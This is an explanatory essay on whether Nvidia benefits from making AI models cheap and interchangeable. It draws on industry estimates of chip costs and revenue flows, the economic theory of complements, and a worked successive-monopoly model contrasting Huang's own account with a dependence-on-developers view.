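# Nvidia's market power and whether chip makers turn AI models into commodities

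## Who makes AI chips, who buys them and who builds models

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power. Nearly every large technology company buys from it, and several of these customers also design their own chips or build AI models that compete with each other's. Investors, economists and officials disagree about what Nvidia wants from these customers.

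### Chips and the factories behind them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with a user's input to produce text, images or code. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and an accelerator is a chip that does a great many of these operations at once. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs, or graphics processing units, because they descend from graphics chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it launched in 2022. That was six times the price of Nvidia's 2016 flagship, but the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Researchers now count other chips in "H100-equivalents".

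Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Patel outlined the process in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia sends a design file to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC fabricates the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and joins them in one package with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan then assembles the racks.

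High-bandwidth memory moves data to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy, and it has become the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63% of component spending on accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 13% for the logic dies. TSMC and the memory makers buy their equipment from firms such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on silicon.

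Nvidia's competitors depend on the same factories as Nvidia. Chiam, Xie and Wang reported in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that all the main accelerator families were moving to a single TSMC process, N3. They expected AI chips to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and TSMC to fall short of demand throughout. So a company with a better design still has to secure manufacturing capacity at TSMC and enough memory for its chips.

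Some of the largest buyers design their own accelerators, known as custom chips, usually with a partner's help. Google develops its TPU with Broadcom, and Amazon develops its Trainium with support from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia accounted for about half of all accelerators sold by the end of 2025 and more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. TPU shipments have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips. Together these have the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s, double that of the previous quarter's shipments.

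An accelerator also needs software that translates a programmer's code into instructions the chip can run. Nvidia's programming platform is CUDA, and researchers first wrote much of today's AI software for it. Huang told Patel that developers want their code to run on as many machines as possible, that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are already in use, and that every cloud has them. Patel agreed that a professor running experiments needs CUDA, but pointed out that the biggest customers can write their own low-level code and that OpenAI has its own tool for this, Triton.

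### Clouds, large and small

Nvidia often sells through server makers, which combine accelerators with processors, memory and network links and deliver finished racks. Most of the racks go to companies that run data centres. A cloud company provides the building, electricity, cooling and staff, and rents out computing power for periods from an hour to many years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre with one gigawatt of equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

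Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected AI investment for the year at nearly $700 billion. Nvidia told investors that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI thinks these are Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta, and attributes about 21% of the 2025 total to Microsoft. Amazon and Google are on that list despite having their own custom chips, because many of their cloud customers still prefer Nvidia's.

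Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies that mainly rent out accelerators. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) found that Nvidia charged neoclouds and hyperscalers similar prices for GPUs, but that a neocloud could pay twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same Nvidia network switch. Hyperscalers have engineers who can design a cheaper network, while neoclouds tend to buy Nvidia's ready-made one. The difference amounts to only about 10% of the capital cost of a full system.

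### Developers, and the two things they do with chips

Frontier developers train the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of these developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory use their parent companies' chips. SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, which also rents computing capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

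Epoch AI's central estimates of five AI developers' computing power at the end of 2025 ranged from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI, with Anthropic at 1.2 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. These five developers are not the whole market, since Epoch AI judges that most AI computing power probably goes to something other than frontier AI.

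Training a model means adjusting its parameters over a very large set of examples until its output improves. It takes thousands of accelerators for weeks, and the developer pays for it before selling anything. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a request, so its cost grows with every request. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. It also estimates that the training runs that produced finished models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development, and that much of the rest went on experiments.

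Developers sell subscriptions or charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. Anthropic does not publish that model's parameters, but other developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026. The American firm Fireworks now sells access to it from servers in the United States, and the coding company Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model. Firms that host another developer's open-weight model pay to run it but not to train it.

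### Where a dollar goes

No single set of accounts shows how a customer's money moves through this chain, but published figures allow a rough reconstruction. Anthropic is the best starting point because it disclosed its finances when it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. By Sacra's reading of the filing, Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter and spent $9.863 billion, or 58 cents of each dollar, on computing and infrastructure. Its other operating costs came to about 45 cents, leaving an operating loss of 3 cents.

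*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company blamed its loss for the quarter mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost it significantly more than long ones. Three months earlier, the computing share had been 48 cents, based on the revenue and costs in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

Both figures include the cost of training. In May 2026 Nishball and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference was over 70%, meaning that the direct cost of answering requests was less than 30 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of its other spending on computing goes towards models it has not yet released.

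The table shows where the 58 cents goes next. Margins at clouds and server makers vary by contract, so those two rows use round numbers for illustration. The table also counts every accelerator the clouds bought as Nvidia's, although Anthropic relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's custom chips.

| Who receives the money | Cents received | Cents passed on | Source of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
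| Model developer | 100 | 58 | Reported: Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
| Cloud company | 58 | 29 | Illustration: 10 cents of profit, then 60% of the remaining costs for servers |
| Server maker | 29 | 24 | Illustration: 5 cents for assembly and other parts |
| Nvidia | 24 | 5 | Estimate: 80% gross margin on one chip |
| Memory makers, TSMC and other suppliers | 5 | not traced | Estimate: just over 2 cents for memory, about 1.5 for TSMC |

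The 60% figure for servers comes from Epoch AI, which modelled a hyperscaler's data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems and spread the purchase price over the equipment's working life. The estimated yearly cost is about $8.5 billion per gigawatt, but it rises to $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Nvidia's row is based on the B200, a chip from the same generation. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks that cost into $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, less than 15% for the logic die, and smaller items. The 19 cents that stay with Nvidia in the table are not all profit, because Epoch AI leaves research and software out of the production cost. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. The small sums at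 the bottom of the table have some independent support from the broker Bernstein, whose figures appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Bernstein estimated that foundries and memory makers each receive roughly 3–4% of a data centre's capital cost. Even if the illustrative rows were wrong by several cents, Nvidia would still keep far more of the dollar than the factories that make its chips.

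### What happened to the PC makers

Economists call a product commoditised when several suppliers sell near-equal substitutes for it, so that buyers choose on price and the price falls towards cost. The personal computer is a familiar example. IBM launched its PC in 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, and both suppliers remained free to sell to other companies. Compaq and then dozens of other firms used compatible parts to build machines that ran the same programs, so customers could switch to a cheaper seller and give up very little.

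PC makers cut prices until most earned thin margins, and IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005. Intel and Microsoft did much better because PC makers could seldom do without Microsoft's operating system and had few alternatives to Intel's processors, while cheaper PCs increased sales for both companies. If the AI industry were similar, model developers would be in the PC makers' position and Nvidia would be in Intel's.

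Observers disagree about whether AI models are becoming commodities and whether Nvidia is pushing them in that direction. Some believe Nvidia uses its investments, its free open-weight models and its lobbying on exports to increase the number of companies selling nearly equal models. Others attribute the same conduct to other motives, or doubt that Nvidia could make models interchangeable even if it tried.

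## Why a chip maker would gain from cheap, interchangeable models

A customer who pays for an AI model's answers also pays for the chips that produce them. If developers take less profit on each answer, prices fall, customers ask for more answers, and more chips are needed to produce them. By this argument, Nvidia would do best if many developers sold nearly equal models at close to cost, as long as Nvidia remained hard to replace. The argument is older than the AI industry, and a short calculation shows how much a chip maker would gain from cheap models and when it would gain nothing.

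### Cheap complements

Two products are complements when people tend to buy them together, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, applied the idea to technology companies in *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He wrote that a company wants its complements to be as cheap as possible, and concluded: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

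Spolsky's main example is the PC. Microsoft kept the right to license its operating system to IBM's competitors because cheaper PCs would increase demand for the operating system. He thought companies gave software away for the same reason. Netscape offered its web browser free in 1994 to sell more of its server software. IBM spent millions on open-source programs because it was turning into a consulting company, and clients who pay less for programs have more to spend on consultants.

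Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, expanded Spolsky's observation into a general account of strategy in *Laws of Tech* (2018). A finished product such as a smartphone depends on many layers, from the radio chip to the apps, and none of them is worth much without the others. A company that dominates one layer can encourage fierce competition in the rest and collect most of what customers are willing to pay. Branwen compares such a company to an arms dealer who sells to all sides, for whom two customers are too few because they can still cooperate against the dealer, and three are much better. The strategy also protects the dominant company, since businesses with thin profits cannot fund research that might threaten it.

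Two of Branwen's cases come from AI. CoreWeave, which rented out GPUs, was an early funder of EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open copy of OpenAI's GPT-3. A free model would give more people a reason to rent GPUs. Stability AI released its Stable Diffusion image models for anyone to download, then found little demand for its own paid services. Branwen writes that the gains went to other businesses, including cut-price GPU hosts. But Stable Diffusion cost very little to train compared with today's frontier models, so the case doesn't show who would pay for those.

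### The argument applied to Nvidia

Several investors and analysts have made the same argument about Nvidia. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, made it in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), just after Nvidia announced a bid for Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. He said Nvidia could widen its customer base by commoditising other layers of the industry. If more competition lowered the prices of models and cloud computing, more of the value would go to chips, and mainly to Nvidia.

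Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis (and no relation to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel), was blunter in *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia. He said Huang would be "screwed" if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the only models, or if only hyperscalers built computing capacity. In his view, Huang backed new AI laboratories, neoclouds and Chinese developers because he wanted a "multipolar world".

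Huang no longer runs Nvidia, which announced his resignation in November 2026. Two days later, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that Nvidia's financial interest in them had not changed. He described that interest as keeping power from concentrating among a few customers who would develop their own chips.

Nvidia's customers can use the same strategy against Nvidia. Rihard Jarc of the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha argued in *Nvidia and the Hyperscalers High Stakes Poker Game* (2026) that Nvidia and the hyperscalers are each trying to commoditise the layer the other serves. In May 2026, Stratechery, the analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter, described Nvidia as "fighting commoditization" in its sales to hyperscalers.

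These writers all infer Nvidia's motives from what would profit it. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) reports that Huang publicly said free AI means more demand for chips, but Nvidia might believe that and still have other reasons for what it does.

### One markup on top of another

The theory of complements explains why Nvidia would like models to be cheap. Economists can use the theory of successive monopoly to work out how much it would earn if they were. In 1838 Augustin Cournot considered two monopolists, one selling copper and the other zinc, whose customers combined the metals to make brass. He showed that the two would charge more in total than a single owner of both metals, and earn less between them. Joseph Spengler made a related point about supply chains in 1950. If a monopolist sells to another monopolist, the second adds its own markup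 to the first's, and both lose sales.

Suppose one vendor sells all AI chips and chips cost nothing to make. (This is not an extreme simplification, since Jarc puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%, which leaves production costs at only a quarter of the price.) Developers need one chip for each unit of AI service and have no other costs. If they sell Q units in total, users pay P = 100 − Q per unit, so each extra unit lowers the price by 1. The vendor first sets a chip price, w. Then n equal developers each decide how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given.

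A developer that sells q units earns (100 − Q − w) × q. Its profit is highest when q = 100 − Q − w. Since all n developers are alike, Q equals nq, and each of them sells (100 − w)/(n + 1) units. Together they buy n(100 − w)/(n + 1) chips, and the vendor earns

w(100 − w) × n/(n + 1).

The first part, w(100 − w), is largest when w is 50, however many developers there are. So the vendor always charges 50 and earns 2,500 × n/(n + 1).

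| Developers | Units sold | Price to users | Vendor earns | Developers earn in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 1,250 | 625 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,667 | 556 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 1,875 | 469 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 2,083 | 347 |
| Perfect competition | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |

The chip vendor earns twice as much when model developers compete perfectly as when there is only one developer, and the entire increase comes from selling more chips.

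A developer's markup reduces the vendor's sales. The sole developer, for example, sells 25 units at 75. To sell a 26th, it would have to cut its price to 74, which would raise its revenue from 1,875 to 1,924. That gain of 49 is less than the 50 it would pay for the extra chip, so it stops at 25. The vendor would have made 50 on that chip at no cost to itself, but the developer has no reason to take the vendor's gain into account.

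With five competing developers, each sells about 8 of the 42 units. If one of them sells an extra unit and this lowers the price by 1, it loses about 8 on its own sales, while its competitors lose about 33 on theirs. Because each developer ignores its competitors' losses, the five together sell more than a sole developer would. Under perfect competition, no developer holds back sales, and the vendor earns as much as it would if it owned the whole industry.

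Most of the gain comes from the first few competitors. A second developer adds 417 to the vendor's earnings. The next three together add another 417, and all developers after the fifth together add at most 417 more. With three developers, the vendor earns three-quarters of the maximum. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competed as hard as the developers in this example, extra chip sales alone would not explain Dylan Patel's claim that Huang should dread a world with only their models. That claim depends more on bargaining power and custom chips.

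The vendor could also recover the lost sales without competition among developers, by selling chips to a sole developer at cost and charging a large upfront fee. The developer would then sell 50 units and make 2,500, nearly all of which the vendor could take as the fee. The vendor could also buy the developer. Branwen considers commoditising cheaper, because a company that takes over neighbouring layers needs a great deal of capital, may face challenges under competition law, and can lose to nimbler specialists in every layer.

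### What changes when chips are scarce

Nvidia cannot make as many chips as its customers want, because supplies of memory and TSMC capacity are limited. The argument so far has assumed a vendor without this limit. SiliconANGLE, analysing the results Nvidia published in August 2026, called supply the limit on its sales. Thompson, quoted in Birchtree's *NVIDIA is doing the iPhone thing*, compares Nvidia to Apple in the iPhone's early years, when revenue depended on how many phones Apple could make. He thinks nobody will know the true demand for Nvidia's chips until they are abundant.

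Suppose the vendor has only 25 chips. Developers can sell only 25 units between them, so users get the same amount of AI and pay 75 per unit however many developers there are. A sole developer would pay 50 for each chip and keep the remaining 25. Two developers would bid the chip price up to 62.5, and five would bid it up to 70. Under perfect competition it would reach 75, since anyone who could get a chip for less would make a profit. The vendor would then earn 1,875, compared with 1,250 from a sole developer. The additional 625 is the profit the sole developer would have made.

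If the vendor keeps its price at 50, it still sells 25 chips and earns 1,250, so it gains nothing immediately from competition among developers. Under perfect competition, developers would want 50 chips at that price, so the vendor would have to decide who gets the 25 it has. The 625 would go to the companies that receive those chips, or to clouds that rent them out at the market price.

There are signs that this is happening. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel put the usual cost of computing capacity at $10–15 million per megawatt and said SpaceX had charged Anthropic and Google $25 million or more. He asked why Nvidia did not raise its own prices. Lambert sees a related effect among open-weight models, where hosting companies cannot get enough chips and so have little reason to undercut each other. Lambert considers open models far from a commodity while the shortage lasts. Similarly,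 users in the example would still pay 75 if there were a hundred developers.

A vendor that holds its prices steady during a shortage would have to be thinking about later years. Dylan Patel argues that a GPU earns Nvidia the same today whether it goes to CoreWeave or to Google, but that if neoclouds are still in business in five years, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium will be weaker. Nvidia also loses little revenue by favouring small customers during the shortage, because it can sell every chip anyway.

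### Bargaining power and custom chips

In the example, the vendor sets a price and the developers accept it, but large customers can bargain. Ellerbroek estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. A customer that buys a tenth of Nvidia's output has leverage that a start-up buying a thousandth lacks, because if the larger customer delays an order, Nvidia has to find other buyers for a great many chips.

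According to Jarc, the largest customers have arranged their spending so that they can delay buying chips. They commit years ahead to land, buildings and power, which last 15 to 25 years, but buy chips only months before a data centre opens. He quotes Microsoft's Amy Hood, who told investors that the company could slow the largest component of its spending if demand changed. Being able to wait gives these customers little leverage while others are queuing for the same chips, but it would give them much more if supply caught up.

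Sources disagree on whether small customers currently pay more for GPUs. Dylan Patel says they do not, while a former Nebius employee quoted by Jarc says neoclouds get much smaller discounts. Cheap models alone would also not be enough to give Nvidia weaker buyers, because it bargains with whoever buys the chips, and most developers rent theirs. If a hundred small developers all rented from three hyperscalers, Nvidia would still face three powerful buyers. It needs independent clouds as well as independent developers, which is why Ellerbroek and Dylan Patel both discuss the two together.

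Large customers can also design their own accelerators. Much of the cost of a new chip is in the design, which costs the same whether a company makes a thousand chips or a million. Suppose a design in the example costs 1,000 and the earnings in the table are for one year. A sole developer makes 625 a year and could pay for the design in less than two years. With five developers, each makes 69 a year and would need more than fourteen years. Under perfect competition, developers make no profit and could never pay for the design out of their own earnings.

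The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending* applies this reasoning to Nvidia's free models. It quotes Bill Wong of Info-Tech Research Group, who thinks businesses that pay less for software have more money for hardware. The article adds that free models take revenue from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that those companies could otherwise spend on in-house chips. Branwen had already suggested in a footnote that fear of customers' own chips might explain rumours that Nvidia preferred to sell its scarcest GPUs to Oracle, CoreWeave and AI start-ups rather than to Amazon or Google.

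This motive applies more to OpenAI and Anthropic than to the companies furthest ahead with custom chips. Google can fund the TPU from its advertising profits, and Amazon can fund Trainium from its retail and cloud businesses. Cheap models would leave most of that income intact. They might even help these companies, because a cloud company can run a free model on its own chips and keep the margin it would otherwise have paid to Nvidia.

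### When the argument fails

Cheap models increase demand for accelerators in general, but Nvidia benefits only if customers then choose its accelerators. Spolsky describes how Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, got this wrong. Sun promoted free software, which made sense because software is a complement of computers. But it also promoted Java, a programming language whose programs could run on any maker's machine. Java made it easier for customers to switch to cheaper hardware, and Sun risked having nothing left to sell at a good margin. A free model that ran equally well on every accelerator could expose Nvidia to the same risk.

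Spolsky also doubted that hardware companies could commoditise software even when they had good reason to. People can move a hard drive from one computer to another without noticing, but they find even small differences between programs annoying. In his example of games consoles, Microsoft could use a layer of software to make video chips interchangeable, but video chip companies could hardly do the same to games, because a player who wants *Halo* will not accept a different game. He may have had Nvidia in mind, since it made the graphics chip for the first Xbox.

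The argument also depends on how much demand rises when prices fall. Nishball and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference was over 70%, so a price of 100 could fall to about 30 if competition removed that margin. If each 1% cut in price raised use by about 1%, customers would use 3.3 times as much and Nvidia could sell far more chips. If demand were inelastic, with each 1% cut raising use by only 0.2%, total use would rise by just 27%. Nvidia would then have to raise its own prices to gain much, which it could do in a shortage.

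Customers at the frontier may care more about quality than price. Dylan Patel says most of the leading developers' revenue has stayed with their best models, even when those cost more. If lower prices don't lead customers to use much more AI, Nvidia has a particular problem when models become cheap because they need fewer chips, since the extra use won't make up for the lost chip sales. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an efficient open-weight model that made investors question how much hardware AI companies needed, and The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* mentions the stock market turmoil that followed.

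A more serious difficulty is that Nvidia also sells chips for training, which developers buy with their profits or with money from investors who expect profits later. Dylan Patel says a leading developer can spend $10 on computing capacity for inference, take in $50 and put all of the profit into training. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic took about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026, and that a leading developer uses about 60% of its capacity for research and training. That would put nearly a fifth of all new capacity into research and training at two companies, although much of it consists of custom chips. If investors came to expect models to become commodities, they might stop paying for this well before it happened.

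In the example, if a sole developer spent its entire profit of 625 on training chips, the vendor's earnings would rise from 1,250 to 1,875, still less than the 2,500 it would earn under perfect competition. So the vendor would lose from competition only if less training also made models less useful. Suppose that nobody could afford to train better models, and that the most any user would pay for the older ones was 80 instead of 100. Under perfect competition the vendor would then charge 40 and earn 1,600, less than the 1,875 it would earn with the sole developer. The two would earn it the same amount if the most any user would pay was about 87, or about 71 if the sole developer spent none of its profit on chips.

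*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different economic model. It describes a company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model to other businesses, which train it further on their own data and then compete for customers. When these businesses compete harder on price, they use less data for the extra training, and the supplier loses revenue both from that training and from later use. The supplier's total profit can fall as a result if the businesses already compete strongly on quality. Stronger competition on quality always raises its profit. The supplier sells models, not chips, but Nvidia also depends on customers that pay once to improve a product and again to run it. Nvidia may therefore prefer that developers compete by spending more on training rather than by cutting prices.

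If developers could not afford to train models, their chip supplier might have to help pay. Branwen notes that Apple has lent money to hardware makers to develop the materials and manufacturing methods it wanted, and that this failed with sapphire screens for the iPhone. Nvidia could similarly pay for models, but the cost would reduce what it gained from making them cheap.

Finally, Nvidia owns shares in some developers, and those shares lose value if the developers' profits disappear. When chips are plentiful, the vendor would usually still prefer competition among developers. A 10% stake in the sole developer would bring in 62.5, while perfect competition would add 1,250 to the vendor's chip earnings. In a shortage with steady chip prices, competition would add nothing to those earnings, so even a small stake could give the vendor a reason to want the developer it partly owns to get the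 chips and keep its profits.

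## Two other accounts of what Nvidia wants

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, gave a different account, saying that Nvidia sells more chips when the whole AI industry does well, including the developers. A third account starts from Nvidia's sources of revenue. A few frontier developers are behind a large share of its orders, and they can keep ordering only while investors expect them to make profits. All three accounts explain some of the same conduct, but they differ on whether Nvidia would gain if the developers' profits disappeared.

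### The five-layer cake

Huang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI was "a five-layer cake", according to Nvidia's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) lists the layers, from the bottom up, as energy, chips, infrastructure such as data centres, models, and applications. Each layer depends on the ones below it.

Huang told Patel that "every single layer has to succeed" while arguing against export controls, which he thinks take a market away from chip makers to help model developers. So he was defending his own layer, chips, at least as much as the others.

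He also said Nvidia should do "as much as needed, as little as possible", which meant taking on work only if nobody else would do it. Nvidia spent 20 years on CUDA, losing money on it for most of that time, because he believed no other company would have built it. Many companies were willing to run clouds, so Nvidia left that business to them. But he said CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. Patel asked how this fitted with his denial that Nvidia was propping up neoclouds. Huang replied that these companies had come to Nvidia for help and needed a business plan and expertise of their own. Nvidia decides what counts as needed, so his rule leaves a lot of room for judgement.

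Huang said that Nvidia tries to invest in all the leading developers and avoids picking winners. He gave Nvidia's own history as the reason. When it started, there were 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, and it was the only one that survived, even though its first design was so wrong that an observer would have ranked it most likely to fail.

Huang gave a more commercial explanation for investing in OpenAI and Anthropic. Early on, Anthropic had needed billions of dollars, more than venture capitalists would risk. Google and Amazon provided the money, and Anthropic used their chips in return. Huang called letting this happen his mistake and said he would not repeat it. By the time of the interview, Nvidia had reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. He had already defended such investments in Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts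 continued strong demand* (2025), arguing that Nvidia's chips should power all the top models.

Huang's principles may matter less now that he has left. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) quotes the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, saying that Nvidia's ambition and commitment to customers will not change. Kerravala thinks Nvidia has yet to show who decides its long-term direction.

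### "Free AI should be great for hardware"

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to frontier models in performance at a much lower price, and investors sold shares in Nvidia and other chip makers. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, Huang said investors had misunderstood how cheap models affect chip sales, as they had with DeepSeek. "Free AI should be great for hardware," he said. He had made the same point about DeepSeek's R1 model in his March essay, crediting it with more applications and therefore more demand for chips and energy.

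So far, this is the complement argument, that cheap models increase chip sales. Huang also favoured having many models, though he gave security as the reason. He said that if everyone relied on one model, attackers would have a single target.

He parted from the complement argument over what happens to developers. He told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had no need to fear open models, which give more people a first taste of AI. Many of these people would later pay for a closed service because it was more convenient, more reliable or better. He also wanted Anthropic to offer its restricted Mythos model to everyone, which is an odd thing to ask for if he hoped to weaken Anthropic. (It would also have increased demand for chips.)

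Whether free models help a closed developer depends on how many people upgrade to its paid service and how many of its customers leave. Suppose a developer has 100 paying customers, and a free model attracts 200 people who have never used AI. If 5% of the newcomers upgrade to the paid service and 15% of the paying customers leave for the free model, the developer gains 10 customers and loses 15. If 10% of the newcomers upgrade, it gains 20 and loses 15. It might also have to cut its prices to keep its remaining customers. In both cases the number of people using AI triples, from 100 to 300, so Huang could have been right about hardware even if he was wrong to reassure the developers.

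Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter after Kimi K3's release, up 103% from a year earlier. The model did not cause a collapse in orders. But Nvidia was selling every chip it could get made, so its revenue is weak evidence of whether Kimi K3 raised or lowered demand.

Huang's praise of developers is weak evidence of what Nvidia wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic were his customers, so he was unlikely to say publicly that he wanted their profits to shrink, even if he did. Nishball and colleagues point out that Nvidia also faces growing antitrust scrutiny, which would have given him another reason to be tactful. His praise of free models is stronger evidence, because he was defending Chinese open models while OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about them.

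### Dependence on a few developers

Nvidia made 93% of its revenue in that quarter from data centres, mostly from a few large customers. *Your AI supplier's concentration risk is your risk* (Neely, 2026) cites one of Nvidia's financial filings, in which Nvidia's three largest direct customers provided 44% of its revenue in the first half of the financial year and five customers accounted for about 70% of the money it was owed. Direct customers can be server makers that build for someone else, so these figures don't show who ends up using the chips.

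According to Neely, Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argues that Nvidia depends on a handful of large customers, and that the cloud companies among them earn much of their AI revenue from Anthropic and OpenAI. He also says OpenAI alone accounts for about half of Oracle's roughly $600 billion in contracted future sales. Neely notes that Eisman has a financial stake in his views.

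In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), management made a similar point more optimistically, listing rising spending by model developers as one source of growth. It described a cycle in which more computing power leads to better models, which lead to more use and higher profits. The developers it named included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but also smaller ones such as Mistral and Reflection.

Nishball and colleagues also connect developers' finances to Nvidia's sales. They argue that most of the gains from AI have moved from infrastructure companies to model developers, and that the money developers and neoclouds raise goes directly into GPU orders. They call Nvidia "the central bank of AI" because it supports the companies around it and charges them less than they would pay. They think Nvidia may do this to avoid antitrust trouble, build long-term demand, and give customers less reason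 to switch to other chips. If so, Nvidia leaves money with developers partly because it expects to get much of it back through GPU orders.

Neither Eisman nor Nishball and colleagues say that Nvidia would lose if models became cheap. Eisman warns about fragile finances, and Nishball and colleagues expect the leading developers to keep their profits. But Nvidia could lose if those profits pay for training. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how large the loss could be. Anthropic spent 58 cents per dollar of revenue on computing. If its margin had not changed since May, about 30 cents of that paid for answering requests and about 28 for training and research.

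Suppose competition cuts the price of answers by 70%, to just the cost of producing them, and the developer can no longer afford any training. Use would have to almost double for the developer to spend as much on computing as before. If each 1% cut in price raised use by 1%, spending on computing would rise from 58 to 100, and chip makers would gain a great deal. If each 1% cut raised use by only 0.2%, spending would fall to 38, about a third less. Spending would stay the same if each 1% cut raised use by a little over 0.5%. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between inference and research in 2025, so use of its models would also have to about double.

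This is an extreme case, because training would not stop everywhere. Google could pay for it from advertising revenue, and Nvidia could pay for some itself. During a shortage, other customers would also buy the chips that developers no longer wanted. But the calculation leaves out the demand that better models would have created. So the choice between the complement and dependence accounts depends largely on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper, and on who would pay for training if developers could not.

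Outside finance can only delay the problem. In August 2026 Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Dave Vellante warned in SiliconANGLE that "independent capital is not independent demand" (*Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to fail?*, 2026). Investors can pay for a data centre, but a tenant still has to earn enough from AI to pay the rent.

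Dependence could also push Nvidia to look for other customers. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* argues that some of the largest buyers may cut back over time, which gives Nvidia a good reason to invest in neoclouds and AI companies. Huang seemed to welcome a wider market too. When Nvidia reported results in August 2026, he said that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" a year earlier, and that several frontier developers were now growing at once. That fits the complement argument, in which Nvidia prefers to have many customers. But he also called the output of AI models "productive and profitable", and Nvidia could want more developers without wanting their profits to be low.

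### What each account predicts

| Nvidia's decision | Cheap complements | Huang's account | Dependence on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets scarce chips | Small clouds and new developers ahead of hyperscalers | Customers in order of purchase, once their data centres are ready | Clouds that serve the leading developers |
| Where to invest | Challengers, to increase competition | Any serious developer or cloud that cannot raise enough elsewhere | The leading developers when their funding falls short, and possible replacements for them |
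| Which open models to support | Models good enough to take paying customers from the leaders | Models that bring in new users | Models that add users without reducing the leaders' profits |
| Whether to sell to China | Yes, because Chinese developers sell cheap models | Yes, so that developers everywhere build on Nvidia's chips | Yes, unless Chinese models cost the leaders more business than the sales bring in |

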